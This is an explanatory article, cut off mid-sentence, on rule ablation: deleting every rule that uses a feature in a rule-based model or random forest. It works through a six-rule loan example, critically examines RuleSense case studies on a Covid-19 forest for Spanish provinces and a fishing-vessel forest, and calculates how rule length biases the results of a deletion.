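# Removing a feature's rules to judge its role in a rule-based model

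## Rules, rule sets and the removal of a feature

A rule-based model is a machine-learning model made up of if-then rules. A lender's model might contain the rule "if income is high and savings are high, then grant the loan", and anyone can read it to see how the model treats such applicants. Reading becomes impractical once there are thousands of rules, so analysts need a way to summarise the role of a single input. One way is rule ablation, in which the analyst picks an input, deletes every rule that uses it, and compares the remaining rules with the full set.

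An analyst can remove a feature's rules with a spreadsheet filter. It is much less obvious what the analyst can conclude from comparing the model with and without those rules. That depends partly on where the rules came from and partly on what the analyst counts after removing them.

### Conditions, rules and how they combine

A feature is an input variable of the model, such as age or speed. A condition is one test on one feature, such as "speed below 5". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and attaches a prediction to them. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if age is above 50 and blood pressure is at most 140. Some rules predict a number instead of a class. For example, a rule in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues,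 2020) predicts an ozone level in Los Angeles of 7 when the temperature is below 65°F and 19 otherwise. Everything below concerns rules that predict classes.

A rule's coverage is the set of cases that satisfy all its conditions. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, measures a rule by its frequency (the proportion of cases it covers), its error (the proportion of those cases it misclassifies) and its length (the number of conditions). Of two rules with the same length, one may cover half of all applicants and the other only three people, but rule ablation counts each rule once.

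A rule set is an unordered collection of rules. Two of its rules may cover the same case and disagree, so the set needs a way to decide between them. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* mentions majority voting, which may give more weight to the more accurate rules. Rules that never overlap avoid this problem, but Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) observe in *RuleMatrix* that each rule then usually has to be much more complex.

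In a rule list, the first rule that applies determines the prediction. *Rule Lists*, a web page about the CORELS program, which learns such lists, gives a toy example. If age is over 25, predict that the person does not like sports; otherwise, if the person lives in the eastern United States, predict the same; otherwise, if the person wears glasses, predict the same; otherwise, predict that the person likes sports. The first rule applies to a 50-year-old, and the third applies to a 24-year-old from the western states who wears glasses. The page's commentary mistakenly uses the last line for the 24-year-old because it doesn't account for her glasses.

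The third line mentions only glasses, yet it applies only to people aged 25 or under who live outside the eastern states, because earlier lines have already decided everyone else's case. Each rule in a list therefore has unstated conditions that depend on the rules above it. If an analyst deletes the age rule, the glasses rule starts to decide new cases, although its wording has not changed. Rule ablation is easier to interpret on a rule set, because each rule states all its conditions.

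The last line of the sports example is a default rule. It has no conditions and assigns any case that no other rule covers to a default class, usually the most frequent class among those uncovered cases. A rule set can also have a default rule, which ensures that the model makes a prediction for every possible input.

### From trees and forests to rules

Many rule sets come from decision trees. A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests: a case starts at the root, takes one branch at each test according to its own values, and ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. Suppose the lender's tree tests income at the root, then savings, and then age wherever income and savings point in different directions. It has six leaves, and each path from the root to a leaf gives one rule:

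- if income is high and savings are high, grant;
- if income is high, savings are low and age is over 30, grant;
- if income is high, savings are low and age is 30 or under, refuse;
- if income is low, savings are high and age is over 30, grant;
- if income is low, savings are high and age is 30 or under, refuse;
- if income is low and savings are low, refuse.

Deng's algorithm extracts rules from a tree by starting at the root with an empty list of conditions and adding the condition for each branch on the way down. When it reaches a leaf, it stores the accumulated conditions and the leaf's prediction as a rule. A tree whose longest path has *d* tests has at most 2^*d* leaves (*Generating Explainable Rule Sets from Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming*, 2021), so it yields at most 2^*d* rules. Every case follows exactly one path, so the rules from a single tree don't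 overlap and together cover every case.

The construction also puts the root feature in every rule of the tree, so deleting the rules that use that feature deletes the whole tree.

Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, converted trees to rules, then used the training cases to generalise the individual rules and refine the collection as a whole. He reported that the result was usually simpler than the original tree and more accurate on new cases. In lecture slides, Paulheim (2019) notes that after simplification a case may match several rules, or it may match none. Dropping a condition can produce only the first effect, since a rule with fewer conditions covers at least as many cases as before. Deleting whole rules, as rule ablation does, can leave some cases with no matching rule.

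A random forest consists of many decision trees. The training algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest assigns each case the class that most of its trees predict. Together, the rules of all the trees form a very large rule set. Andrienko and colleagues, whose RuleSense tool helps analysts explore such rule sets, obtained 9,939 distinct rules from a forest of 100 trees.

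The number of rules depends on how they are extracted as well as on the forest. Bénard and colleagues typically start from about 10,000 rules, but they turn every node below the root into a rule, not only the leaves. A tree with two levels of tests then gives six rules, two with one condition and four with two, while using only the leaves would give four. If only the second-level tests concern savings, savings appear in four of the six rules when every node is used and in all four when only the leaves are.

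Other choices have similar effects. Deng considers the class at a leaf unreliable when it rests on only part of the training data, and suggests giving each rule the most frequent class among all the training cases that satisfy its conditions. This can change a rule's class without changing its conditions. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) warns that deep rules, which have many conditions, can be difficult to understand. Deep rules also tend to mention more features, so deleting the rules that mention any one feature removes more rules.

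Rules from a forest normally repeat and contradict one another, because different trees learn from different samples. Any given case satisfies one rule from each tree, so in a forest of 100 trees, 100 rules apply at once and their vote determines the prediction. A list of the rules alone does not show how the votes are split. One of the machine-learning experts who assessed RuleSense for Andrienko and colleagues criticised the tool for treating the rules in isolation and not fully capturing the weighted vote behind the final prediction.

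Analysts can obtain rules even for a model that contains none, such as a neural network. Ming and colleagues estimate the distribution of the training data, draw new cases from it, label them with the network's predictions, and train a rule list on the result. Such rules are called surrogate rules, and their fidelity is the proportion of cases on which they give the same prediction as the original model. Rule ablation on surrogate rules directly changes the surrogate, not the original model, and at a fidelity of 90 per cent the two give different predictions in one case out of ten.

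### Rule ablation step by step

Call the rule set *R* and the feature under study *F*.

1. For each rule in *R*, note which features its conditions use. A rule that requires speed above 3 and speed below 9 counts once for speed.
2. Split *R* into the rules that have at least one condition on *F* and the rules that have none.
3. Delete the first group. Leave every rule in the second group as it stands, and do not retrain anything.
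4. Compute the class distribution and the feature usage of the rules before and after the deletion, and compare them.

The class distribution of the rules is the share of rules that predict each class. For a class *k*,

*p*(*k*) = (number of rules that predict *k*) ÷ (number of rules).

Feature usage is the share of rules that have a condition on a given feature *G*:

*u*(*G*) = (number of rules with a condition on *G*) ÷ (number of rules).

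Analysts often want usage within one class, which has the same form with both counts restricted to that class:

*u*(*G* | *k*) = (number of rules that predict *k* and have a condition on *G*) ÷ (number of rules that predict *k*).

To express the change in class distribution as a single number, take the absolute difference for each class, add the differences up, and halve the sum:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*_before(*k*) − *p*_after(*k*)|, with the sum running over all classes *k*.

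The sum is halved because it counts each shift twice, once as a loss for one class and once as a gain for another. If three classes have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the deletion and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after it, then *D* = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the distribution has moved. *D* is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two distributions have no class in common. If every rule uses *F*, the deletion leaves no rules, and *D* and the usage figures are undefined.

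Here *p*(*k*) is a share of rules, which can differ greatly from the share of cases that the model assigns to class *k*. If nine applicants in ten have high income and high savings, the lender grants at least nine loans in ten, even though half of the rules in its model lead to refusal. Andrienko and colleagues count rules deliberately because they want to audit a model's logic without needing its data. They also argue that weighting by coverage can hide an implausible rule that affects few cases but matters for safety. That seems a good reason for an auditor to count rules. They describe rule counts as diagnostic cues about the logic, not as direct measures of predictive importance.

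### A loan example with six rules

Now take a lender with these six rules:

- grant if income is high and savings are high;
- grant if income is high and age is over 30;
- grant if savings are high and age is over 30;
- refuse if income is low and savings are low;
- refuse if income is low and age is 30 or under;
- refuse if savings are low and age is 30 or under.

The lender requires at least two favourable facts out of three. An applicant with all three satisfies all three granting rules, but no applicant can satisfy both a granting rule and a refusing rule, so the set needs no vote. It also needs no default class, because every applicant satisfies at least one rule.

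Income appears in four of the rules. Deleting those four rules leaves "grant if savings are high and age is over 30" and "refuse if savings are low and age is 30 or under".

| | All rules | After deleting the income rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 6 | 2 |
| Share that grant | 3/6 | 1/2 |
| Usage of income | 4/6 | 0/2 |
| Usage of savings | 4/6 | 2/2 |
| Usage of age | 4/6 | 2/2 |

Removing the income rules deletes two thirds of the model but leaves the share of granting rules at one half, so *D* = 0. An analyst who looked only at the class distribution might decide that income hardly matters. The usage of savings and of age rises from two thirds to one because it is now computed over only the two remaining rules, which are unchanged. Looking only at this rise might lead an analyst to decide, wrongly, that the model relies more on these features without income. Neither comparison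 shows that an applicant of 25 with high savings, whom the full set could always classify, now matches no rule.

The tree described earlier gives the same decision as these six rules for every possible applicant, since it too grants the loan exactly when at least two of the three facts are favourable. All six of the tree's rules use income and savings, but only four use age. Deleting the rules that use age therefore leaves two, while deleting those that use income leaves none. The lending policy treats the three features alike, so this difference comes entirely from the order in which the tree happens to test them.

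### Other ways to take a feature away

"Removing a feature" can also refer to several other operations. Condition removal deletes the conditions on the feature and keeps the rest of each rule, so "grant if income is high and savings are high" becomes "grant if savings are high". Refitting trains a new model on data without the feature. Changing an input leaves the model unchanged and alters one value in a case, such as an applicant's income from high to low, to see whether the prediction differs.

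*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the feature's influence. To remove a feature, some methods substitute a default value, some average over many possible values, and some train separate models. The behaviour they examine is always a prediction or a loss, which is a numerical measure of how wrong the predictions are. Rule ablation in its usual form instead examines the composition of the remaining rules, which does not require a prediction.

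Covert and colleagues also explain why removal is such a natural approach to explanation. They link it to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a situation that has some factor with one that lacks it but is otherwise the same. Rule ablation does not meet the "otherwise the same" requirement, because deleting the lender's four income rules also deletes two conditions on savings and two on age.

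### Three questions about a feature

People who carry out a rule ablation may be hoping to learn any of three things, and they do not always say which.

An analyst may want to know which features occur in the rules, in what combinations, and for which classes. The analyst can find this out by counting, without any data. Income, for example, occurs in four of the lender's six rules, always with exactly one other feature. An auditor can also filter for rules that predict a class without mentioning a feature that experts think essential to it, and then read those rules one by one.

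Or they may want to know what drives the model's predictions, which requires applying the full rule set to cases, including any vote or default class it relies on. If an applicant is 25 and has high savings, the lender grants the loan if income is high and refuses it if income is low, so income determines the outcome. An applicant of 40 with the same savings gets the loan whether income is high or low, although the count of four rules in six is the same for both applicants.

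The most ambitious question is what causes the outcome in the world. The lender would ask whether a higher income makes a borrower more likely to repay. This is a question about an intervention, in which somebody sets the borrower's income to a chosen value and holds everything else fixed. A model that learns from past records can make good use of income even without such an effect, if income is a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about something else it is correlated with. Analysts still use rule-based models to investigate questions about the world. Andrienko and colleagues examined a forest of rules about Covid-19 in Spain as a "lens" on the pandemic, and they tried deleting one feature's rules as part of that work.

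## Case reports from two random forests

Andrienko and colleagues use RuleSense to examine two random forests: the Covid-19 forest and one that recognises a fishing vessel's activity from its movement. In both cases they hide or delete part of the rule set, look at what remains, and draw conclusions about the model or the world. They did this work themselves, using what they had learned in earlier collaborations with specialists, and also asked five outside experts to assess the method.

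### The display and its filters

RuleSense shows a rule set as heatmaps, grids that represent numbers by shades of colour. The analyst first divides each feature's range into equal intervals, perhaps four or ten. Each row of a heatmap then stands for one feature in the rules for one class, and each cell stands for one interval. A cell is darker when more of those rules have a condition that includes its interval. If most rules for anchoring require a minimum speed close to zero, the row for anchoring and minimum speed is dark at its left end and pale elsewhere.

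Each row has two bars. The grey bar shows the number of rules that predict the class, and the blue bar over it shows how many of those rules have a condition on the feature. The blue length divided by the grey length is the usage within a class, *u*(*G* | *k*).

An analyst can scan the bars for features that should matter for a class but hardly appear in its rules, and scan the cells for implausible values. The cells can be misread if a feature has been transformed. The vessel model used the logarithm of the distance from port in kilometres, so the left half of the feature's range covered distances below one kilometre. The darkest cells for anchoring lay there, but the rules seemed at first to favour medium to large distances, which made no sense for anchored vessels.

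Filters narrow the display to rules for chosen classes, rules that use or do not use chosen features, or rules whose conditions overlap a chosen range of values. Each filter redraws the display at once, next to an unfiltered view for comparison. Filtering out every rule that uses a feature leaves the same rules as a rule ablation. The rule set changes only when the analyst deletes the selected rules, and the analyst can undo the deletion.

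### Reasons for counting rules

Andrienko and colleagues favor rule counts partly because they want to audit models without data, and partly because of how trees grow. A feature near the root of a tree appears in many of its rules, and a feature that appears often across a forest was selected independently in many trees. They take this as a sign that the forest relies on the feature, but add that a high count can also come from redundant or inconsistent rules, and that the analyst has to explore further to tell which. This caveat is important, as the lender's tree shows. It used income in six rules and age in four, although the lending policy treated the two alike.

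They also defend inspection without data more broadly, because test accuracy cannot guarantee good behaviour in new situations. If the rules make sense, they argue, the model is more likely to behave reasonably on inputs unlike the test data. This is plausible, but neither case study tests it, because neither applies an edited rule set to data from a different setting.

Other designers show coverage. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a tool for forests and similar models, displays each rule's coverage, its confidence, and a score for how far it departs from the majority of rules. Li, Yang and colleagues consulted eight experts from banks and trading companies. One wanted to check the training cases behind a rule before investing money based on it. Another said that unusual rules tend to cover few cases and deserve a closer look for that reason. Andrienko and colleagues worry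 that weighting by coverage hides such rules, but a tool can avoid this problem by displaying coverage without weighting by it. There seems to be little reason to do without the data when they are available.

### Covid-19 in Spanish provinces

The first case uses daily counts of infections and trips in 52 Spanish provinces from April 2020 to May 2021. Andrienko and colleagues converted these counts into events of one to 21 weeks in which the incidence of Covid-19 stayed at one of four levels. A random forest predicts the level from features of the preceding six weeks: the incidence levels in weeks −6 to −2 and the mobility levels in weeks −6 to −1. It also uses Days_passed, the number of days since the pandemic began. Andrienko and colleagues left out incidence in week −1 because governments take time to adjust restrictions to case numbers.

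The forest classified 91.45 per cent of 468 labelled cases correctly, making 40 errors. It yielded 7,173 rules. The authors then deleted two kinds of rule, contradictory and subsumed. Two rules are contradictory when one is strictly more general than the other and they predict different classes, and a rule is subsumed when a more general rule predicts the same class. This left 4,097 rules, 43 per cent fewer, before the analysis of individual features began.

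A subsumed rule is logically redundant but still casts a vote. Suppose one tree has the rule "if incidence in week −2 is high, predict level 4" and another has "if incidence in week −2 is high and mobility is high, predict level 4". A province with high incidence and high mobility gets two votes for level 4 from these rules, but only one after the analyst deletes the second rule. One of the machine-learning experts warned that such deletions can shift the probabilities in the forest as a whole. The authors report no accuracy for the 4,097 rules.

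*Does the Model Think as We Expect?*, a set of slides by Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, gives an intermediate figure for a Covid-19 forest that also has 7,173 rules. The full set made 17 errors (3.63 per cent), and the 6,761 rules left after deleting the contradictory ones made 18. The percentages imply the same 468 cases as in the later paper, yet 17 errors is far fewer than the 40 reported there. The slides list incidence in week −1 among the features and the paper excludes it. This might explain the gap, but it would then be odd for both forests to have the same number of rules. The slides do not give a figure for the set without subsumed rules.

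### Deleting the rules that use time

The overview display showed that rules for all four classes often used Days_passed. To see the model without this time feature, Andrienko and colleagues removed every rule that involved it. This removed 81 per cent of the cleaned rule set and left 784 rules.

They compared the displays before and after. The distributions of the other features looked similar, except that the mobility features showed more distinct patterns afterward, especially in the rules for level 2. From this they inferred that mobility has a "non-negligible role in determining trends". They made the comparison visually and give no number for how similar the distributions were or how much more distinct the mobility patterns became.

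The inference can be read in at least two ways. It could mean that time conditions had obscured what mobility does in the forest, and deleting them revealed it. Or it could mean only that the 784 rules without time conditions use mobility more uniformly, which selection alone could produce. These rules also never decide a case by themselves in the forest, because they vote alongside the rules that use time.

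The paper does not report the accuracy of the 784 rules, how many cases match none of them, or how the remaining votes are split. Testing the rules on the 468 cases would have helped, because if they had predicted nearly as well as the full set, one could at least treat them as a working model and ask how that model uses mobility.

The closest thing to a measure of how time affects performance comes from a different procedure, comparing separately trained forests. In *Leveraging Human-Centered Machine Learning to Create More Explainable Machine Learning Models*, Kathirgamanathan (2025) trained several related forests on the same Spanish data. The basic forest had a mean accuracy of 0.712 in cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. Adding the number of weeks since the start as a feature raised this to 0.748, but the gain of 0.036 may be partly or wholly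 chance, since the reported spreads were ±0.041 and ±0.047. A version that also left out the first 30 days, added the length of the event as a feature, and removed the island provinces reached 0.863.

Andrienko and colleagues also kept Days_passed and used it to divide the rules by the period they refer to. From April to June 2020, rules for level 1 dominated. Rules for levels 2 and 3 became more common over the summer as mobility rose. From mid-September to January, rules for level 4 dominated and those for level 1 disappeared. Rules for level 4 declined from February 2021. They say these patterns show how the model reflects the course of the pandemic and changing norms of behaviour.

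The good match with the known waves is a reasonable check that the forest has learned when they occurred in its training data. It isn't evidence about what caused them, since time can stand in for anything that changed over those months. The disappearance of level 1 may also be misleading. If the filter selects rules by their conditions on Days_passed, it hides the 784 rules without such a condition, and any of those that predict level 1 still apply in the autumn.

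### Rules with and without mobility

Mobility is harder to remove than time because it consists of six features, one for each week. Of the 4,097 rules, 101 use none of the six and 22 use all of them. Most use one or two, usually week −6 or week −1. Removing every rule that uses mobility would therefore leave 101 rules, or 2.5 per cent.

Andrienko and colleagues filtered the rules according to the mobility features each one included and found that the class distributions changed only slightly. They concluded that mobility, though frequently present, is secondary to recent incidence.

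Counting rules alone might have led to the opposite conclusion, since some mobility feature appears in 97.5 per cent of the rules and Days_passed in 81 per cent. This comparison is not very meaningful either, because six features have more chances to appear than one, but it shows that the conclusion depends on which statistic the analyst prefers. A stable class distribution is weak support for a secondary role. The lender's distribution did not change at all when two thirds of the rules were removed. And if one of the subsets consisted of all the rules with some mobility feature, its class shares could not have differed from those of the full set by more than 2.5 percentage points, whatever the role of mobility.

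The authors had better evidence from another display. They mapped the rules so that those with similar mobility conditions lay close together, ignoring all other features, and picked out three groups: one with high mobility in week −1, one with low mobility from week −5 onwards after a higher value in week −6, and one with raised mobility in weeks −5 and −2. Each group contained rules predicting different classes. So mobility conditions alone do not determine what a rule predicts, and the authors describe them as context whose effect depends on the stage of the pandemic.

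Mobility may still make a large difference in particular circumstances. Among rules for the period from August 2020, the authors found a group in which high incidence in week −2 together with high mobility led to level 4, whereas rules for level 2 in the same period often had lower mobility. The slides by Andrienko and colleagues give a sharper example, in which only rules with low mobility predicted level 1 when incidence in week −2 was high. A feature can change the prediction in such cases and still look unimportant when the analyst pools all the rules.

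The data may also explain why the rules use weeks −6 and −1 most. *Mapping Time Lags in Epidemics* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Ponce-de-Leon, 2024) compared trips with Covid-19 cases in the Spanish provinces between August 2020 and February 2021. Many of the correlations were negative at lags of less than two weeks, but those between trips and later cases often became positive at lags beyond four or five weeks. Week −1 falls in the first range and week −6 in the second. Perhaps the trees split on these weeks because they were the ones in which mobility carried the most information, but nobody has checked this for this forest.

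### Fishing vessels

The second forest sorts segments of vessel tracks into four activities: forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, and anchoring. The data, described by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko in *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, come from 71 fishing vessels north-west of France between October 2015 and March 2016. Of the nine features, four describe speed (minimum, lower quartile, median and upper quartile), three describe the shape of the track, and two are the smallest and largest distance from a port. One of the shape features is the trend angle, which is high when a vessel moves steadily away from its starting point.

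*Does the Model Think as We Expect?* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2025), a later set of slides under the same title, reports that the forest's 9,939 distinct rules contain 56,838 conditions. That is an average of 5.7 conditions per rule, which is a lot to keep in mind. In a study of another rule browser, *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), most of the reasoning the researchers observed involved at most two conditions, even though longer rules were on the screen.

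Andrienko and colleagues give the forest's accuracy as 99.33 per cent on 4,798 labelled cases. They cleaned the rule set by first removing 113 contradictory rules, which did not change its accuracy. They then removed 311 subsumed rules, which left 9,515 rules and an accuracy of 99.35 per cent, or one more case classified correctly.

The accuracy figure of 99.33 per cent may overstate the model's performance. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report 97.33 per cent for what appears to be the same forest, since it has the same number of rules at each stage of the cleaning. They tested it on a quarter of the data, which they had held back from training. A quarter of 4,798 is about 1,200 cases, and 97.33 per cent accuracy on those leaves 32 errors. Thirty-two errors in all 4,798 cases would give exactly 99.33 per cent. The two figures therefore agree if the 4,798 cases are the whole data set and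 the forest makes no mistakes on its training cases. The authors do not say this, and I have inferred it from the arithmetic. If it is right, three quarters of the cases on which they tested their deletions were training cases.

The authors hid all rules that used any of the four speed features to see whether the forest could recognise activities without speed. Hiding them together was sensible because the four are likely to be correlated, and a rule without the median may well use a quartile instead. Few rules remained, and many of these relied on the trend angle, sometimes with implausible values. When the authors restricted the angle to values below zero, they found rules that predicted forward movement for a vessel heading back towards its starting point.

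The small remainder shows that nearly all the rules mention speed, but it does not show how much speed contributes to the predictions. A feature can appear in many rules and still contribute little, as another feature in this forest did. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features according to how much each one contributed. The smallest distance from port appeared in many rules for forward movement but had a low SHAP value for that class. They suggest that this feature helps to screen out vessels near a port without being central to the classification.

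They found a similar discrepancy with the curvature of the track. In the heatmaps, the rules for forward movement and for entering or leaving port used curvature in much the same way, with an emphasis on low values. But curvature had the highest SHAP value of any feature for forward movement and a minimal one for port manoeuvres. SHAP values have their own problems, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues mention that such scores can be unstable. Still, it is telling that the display's own developers found features that were prominent in the rules but had little measured influence.

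### Deleting rules that omit a feature

In much of the editing in the vessel case, Andrienko and colleagues did the opposite of a rule ablation, deleting rules that did *not* use a feature they considered essential or that used it with implausible values. For example, they expected any rule about entering or leaving port to use the distance from a port, and found 144 that did not.

| Rules deleted | Number | Reported effect on accuracy |
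|---|---|---|
| Port manoeuvres, no port distance at all | 144 | none |
| Forward movement, no speed feature and an implausible range of trend angles | 2 | none |
| Trawling, minimum speed of 9.95 km/h or more | 7 | none |
| Anchoring, no upper limit on speed | 53 | not given separately |
| Port manoeuvres, no limit on the smallest port distance | 353 | 99.35% to 99.33% |
| Port manoeuvres, smallest port distance above about 0.92 km | 53 | none |

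The deletions add up to 612 and leave 8,903 rules, the total that the authors report. Their description of the second group is ambiguous. They found 23 rules that predicted forward movement without any speed feature, remarked that two of these allowed too broad a range of trend angles, and wrote that removal had no effect on accuracy. The total works out only if they deleted the two and kept the other 21. The later slides confirm this, since they list two such rules and give 8,956 as the number left before the last group of 53 went. (At one point the paper prints 9,903 for the final number of rules, which must be a slip for 8,903.)

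The authors did not delete every rule that lacked speed. They kept 21 that recognise forward movement by other means, presumably because a vessel that steadily leaves its starting point on a straight course is moving forward even if the rule does not include its speed.

The fall from 99.35 to 99.33 per cent comes from a single case, a track segment labelled as a port manoeuvre that came no closer to port than about 3.7 kilometres. After the deletion, the model predicted forward movement. The authors suggest that the label may be wrong and the new prediction better. They may be right, but the same explanation could be offered for almost any case that a deletion turns into an error, and someone would have to check the track to find out.

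Removing 612 rules left the forest with one fewer correct classification, which shows that it does not need them to classify these data. It is less clear that the rules were dispensable because they were implausible. A hundred trees vote on each case, so removing 6 per cent of the rules will often leave the majority unchanged, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report no comparison with 612 rules picked at random. They also consulted the data when choosing which rules to delete. The seven trawling rules applied to between two and six cases and were mostly wrong about them, so deleting them could hardly reduce accuracy. One of the stated criteria for deletion was an accuracy below 50 per cent on the test data, which makes the later test on those data easier to pass.

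Expectations can also be wrong. The earlier slides describe 21 rules in the Covid-19 forest that predicted a fall from level 3 or 4 to level 2 despite high mobility. The authors accepted that the data contain real cases of this kind, and the rules, though they looked like errors, did not cause the model's confusions between levels 2 and 4. The slides also report that 161 of the 6,761 rules without contradictions used no mobility feature. Deleting those 161 left the number of errors at 18, so the forest does not need them. A rule ablation would test whether the forest needs the rules that do use mobility, but the slides give no figure for that.

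### Five expert opinions

Andrienko and colleagues asked four machine-learning experts to assess the method on the vessel model: a mathematician who works as an industrial consultant, a developer of AI for healthcare, a researcher who takes part in applied projects, and a data scientist in industrial and business analytics. None had used interactive displays to explore a model before. They reviewed illustrated slides and answered structured questions, the mathematician in a three-hour interview and the others mainly in writing. Their answers are therefore informed opinions about a demonstration and don't measure how well people work with the tool.

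They liked the overview. The researcher called it an early warning system for models that use the wrong value ranges, and the data scientist thought it was particularly good at exposing predictions that rest on a superficial cue. The healthcare developer said they would hesitate to deploy even a very accurate model if they found surprising implausibilities in it. The mathematician and the researcher thought that anyone who finds a strange rule should check the data before changing the model.

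The data scientist also endorsed a method very close to rule ablation. He observed that excluding the top features sharpens the distributions of the others, and took this as a way to uncover hidden dependencies. The authors reasoned the same way about mobility after deleting the time rules. In both cases, the sharper distributions may come from the selection.

His warnings are more persuasive. He criticised RuleSense for treating rules in isolation from the forest's vote, and added that any account of why a rule excludes certain values is speculative unless the rule is traced back to labelled data. Both objections apply to the Covid-19 inferences, which concern subsets of rules that the authors never ran on cases. The researcher also noted that the method reveals little about inputs that fall entirely outside the existing rules' logic. All four experts warned against reading too much into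 the displays.

The fifth expert, an epidemiologist who knew the course of the pandemic in Spain, discussed the Covid-19 model with the authors in a 90-minute online session, again with slides. The epidemiologist confirmed that the rules reflected the broad phases of the pandemic, agreed that past incidence predicted better than mobility within a province, and said that mobility had mattered most during the initial strict lockdown. That last remark is very unlikely to have come from the forest, because the authors had excluded the data from before April 2020 on account of the strict lockdown, and they describe the first period covered by the rules as a post-lockdown recovery.

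The epidemiologist made the most useful criticism in the paper after looking at the rules without Days_passed: the forest had no direct representation of whether incidence was rising or falling. It had an incidence level for each week and treated the weeks as independent features, so the epidemiologist proposed adding the slope of incidence.

The criticism needs some qualification, because a rule can express a rise by combining two weeks, for instance by requiring level 1 in week −6 and level 3 in week −2. The authors used a statistical method to look for recurring combinations of conditions, and several of those they found were rises and falls of this sort. The forest can therefore pick up trends piecemeal, using two or more conditions for each. The lack of a slope feature is also clear from the list of features, without any deletion. The deletion brought it to the attention of someone who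 knew why it was important.

The epidemiologist also thought that mobility's secondary role was probably due to a missing feature. The forest was given data on how much people moved within their province, but not on how many travelled between provinces. In their study of time lags, Andrienko and colleagues described the underlying data as covering movement both within and between the 52 provinces, but they left the effect of travel between provinces to further analysis. The rule counts could therefore mean either that mobility added little to the prediction of incidence or that the forest had a poor measure of it. Filtering the rules cannot show which explanation is right, because the rules contain no conditions on a feature that the forest was never given.

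The session also depended on help from the authors, who concluded that a specialist without a machine learning background would probably struggle to use the more advanced displays alone.

### Deletion as a diagnostic step

Andrienko and colleagues' recommendations are more cautious than some of their conclusions about mobility. They call rule counts diagnostic cues and do not want software to prune rules automatically. They say contradictions between rules are normal in a forest and may point to ambiguous data or an unstable region of the model. In their view, only a human expert should decide to delete rules, and only with representative validation or test data. Without such data, they consider deletion risky and generally advise against it.

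This advice is consistent with their defence of inspection without data. Hiding rules on a screen doesn't change the model, and an auditor who does so to find rules worth reading needs no test cases. Data becomes necessary when an analyst treats the remaining rules as a smaller model and draws conclusions about how it predicts. The 784 rules without time conditions are a legitimate view of part of the forest, but their predictions are unknown until somebody runs them.

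Case reports like these can firmly establish facts about the particular rule set. For example, anyone with the 4,097 rules can check that 3,313 of them mention Days_passed. Case reports can also refute a general claim by example. The 144 rules that identify port manoeuvres without using the distance from a port count against the claim that a highly accurate forest must have sensible rules. Finally, case reports can show that a procedure is workable and that it sometimes leads an expert to a good question.

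The case reports cannot show how often the procedure would mislead an analyst. The authors chose both models, knew both subjects, and judged most of the patterns by whether they agreed with what was already known about vessels and epidemics. A pattern that agrees with prior knowledge may have come from the model's use of the feature, the way the trees grew, or the selection of rules, and agreement doesn't show which. The epidemiologist's proposals are easier to test, because one could train a new forest with the slope of incidence and the travel between provinces as features and see whether it predicts better, but the authors don't report doing this.

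## What calculation shows about deleting rules

Deleting the time rules from the Covid-19 forest may itself have sharpened the mobility patterns. To check this, an analyst can first calculate the changes in class distribution and feature usage that follow from the form of the rules alone, and then see whether the observed changes are larger.

### Long rules are the likeliest to go

Suppose a model has *N* features and one of its rules uses *L* of them. If those *L* features are a random draw from all *N*, the rule uses *F* with probability *L*/*N*, so it survives the deletion of *F*'s rules with probability

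1 − *L*/*N*.

With twelve features, a two-feature rule survives five times out of six and a six-feature rule only half the time.

Suppose the lender's model now has 12 features and 200 rules. A hundred of the rules grant the loan and use two features each, and the other hundred refuse it and use six each. Each rule's features are drawn at random, so no feature has a special role. Deleting the rules that use any one feature leaves, on average, about 83 granting rules and 50 refusing ones. The share that grant rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and *D* is 0.125. The whole shift comes from the difference in rule length, but an analyst might conclude that the lender used this feature mainly to refuse loans. Real trees can easily produce such a difference in length, since a class that is easy to separate from the others needs fewer tests.

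The deletion also changes the usage of the remaining features. Surviving rules of length *L* contain only the other *N* − 1 features, so each remaining feature's usage among rules of that length rises from *L*/*N* to *L*/(*N* − 1).

| Average usage of any other feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the granting rules | 2/12 = 16.7% | 2/11 = 18.2% |
| In the refusing rules | 6/12 = 50.0% | 6/11 = 54.5% |
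| In all rules | 33.3% | 31.8% |

Usage rises within both classes but falls overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the pooled data. Here the deletion removes more of the long rules because they use more features, so the mean length drops from 4 to 3.5. In general, if the lengths have mean *m* and variance *v*, overall usage of the other features rises when *v* is below *m*(1 − *m*/*N*) and falls when it is above. In the example, *v* is 4 and the limit is 2.67.

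Features do not occur at random in real rules, but one version of the result holds for any rule set. If we delete the rules that use each of the *N* features in turn, restoring the full set each time, a rule with *L* features survives *N* − *L* of the *N* deletions. The average share of rules that survive is therefore exactly 1 − *m*/*N*, where *m* is the mean number of features per rule.

In *Forest-ORE*, a paper on choosing a small set of rules from a random forest, Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) trained forests on artificial data with three features, one of which had no role in determining the class. The forests had 631 rules on average, with about 2.3 features per rule. Deleting one feature's rules would therefore leave about 23 per cent of the rules, averaged over the three features. A small remainder is normal when most rules use most of the features, so it is weak evidence about any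 one feature's role.

### What the two comparisons measure

Exact formulas for the results of a deletion need no assumption about randomness. The share of rules that predict class *k* after the deletion is

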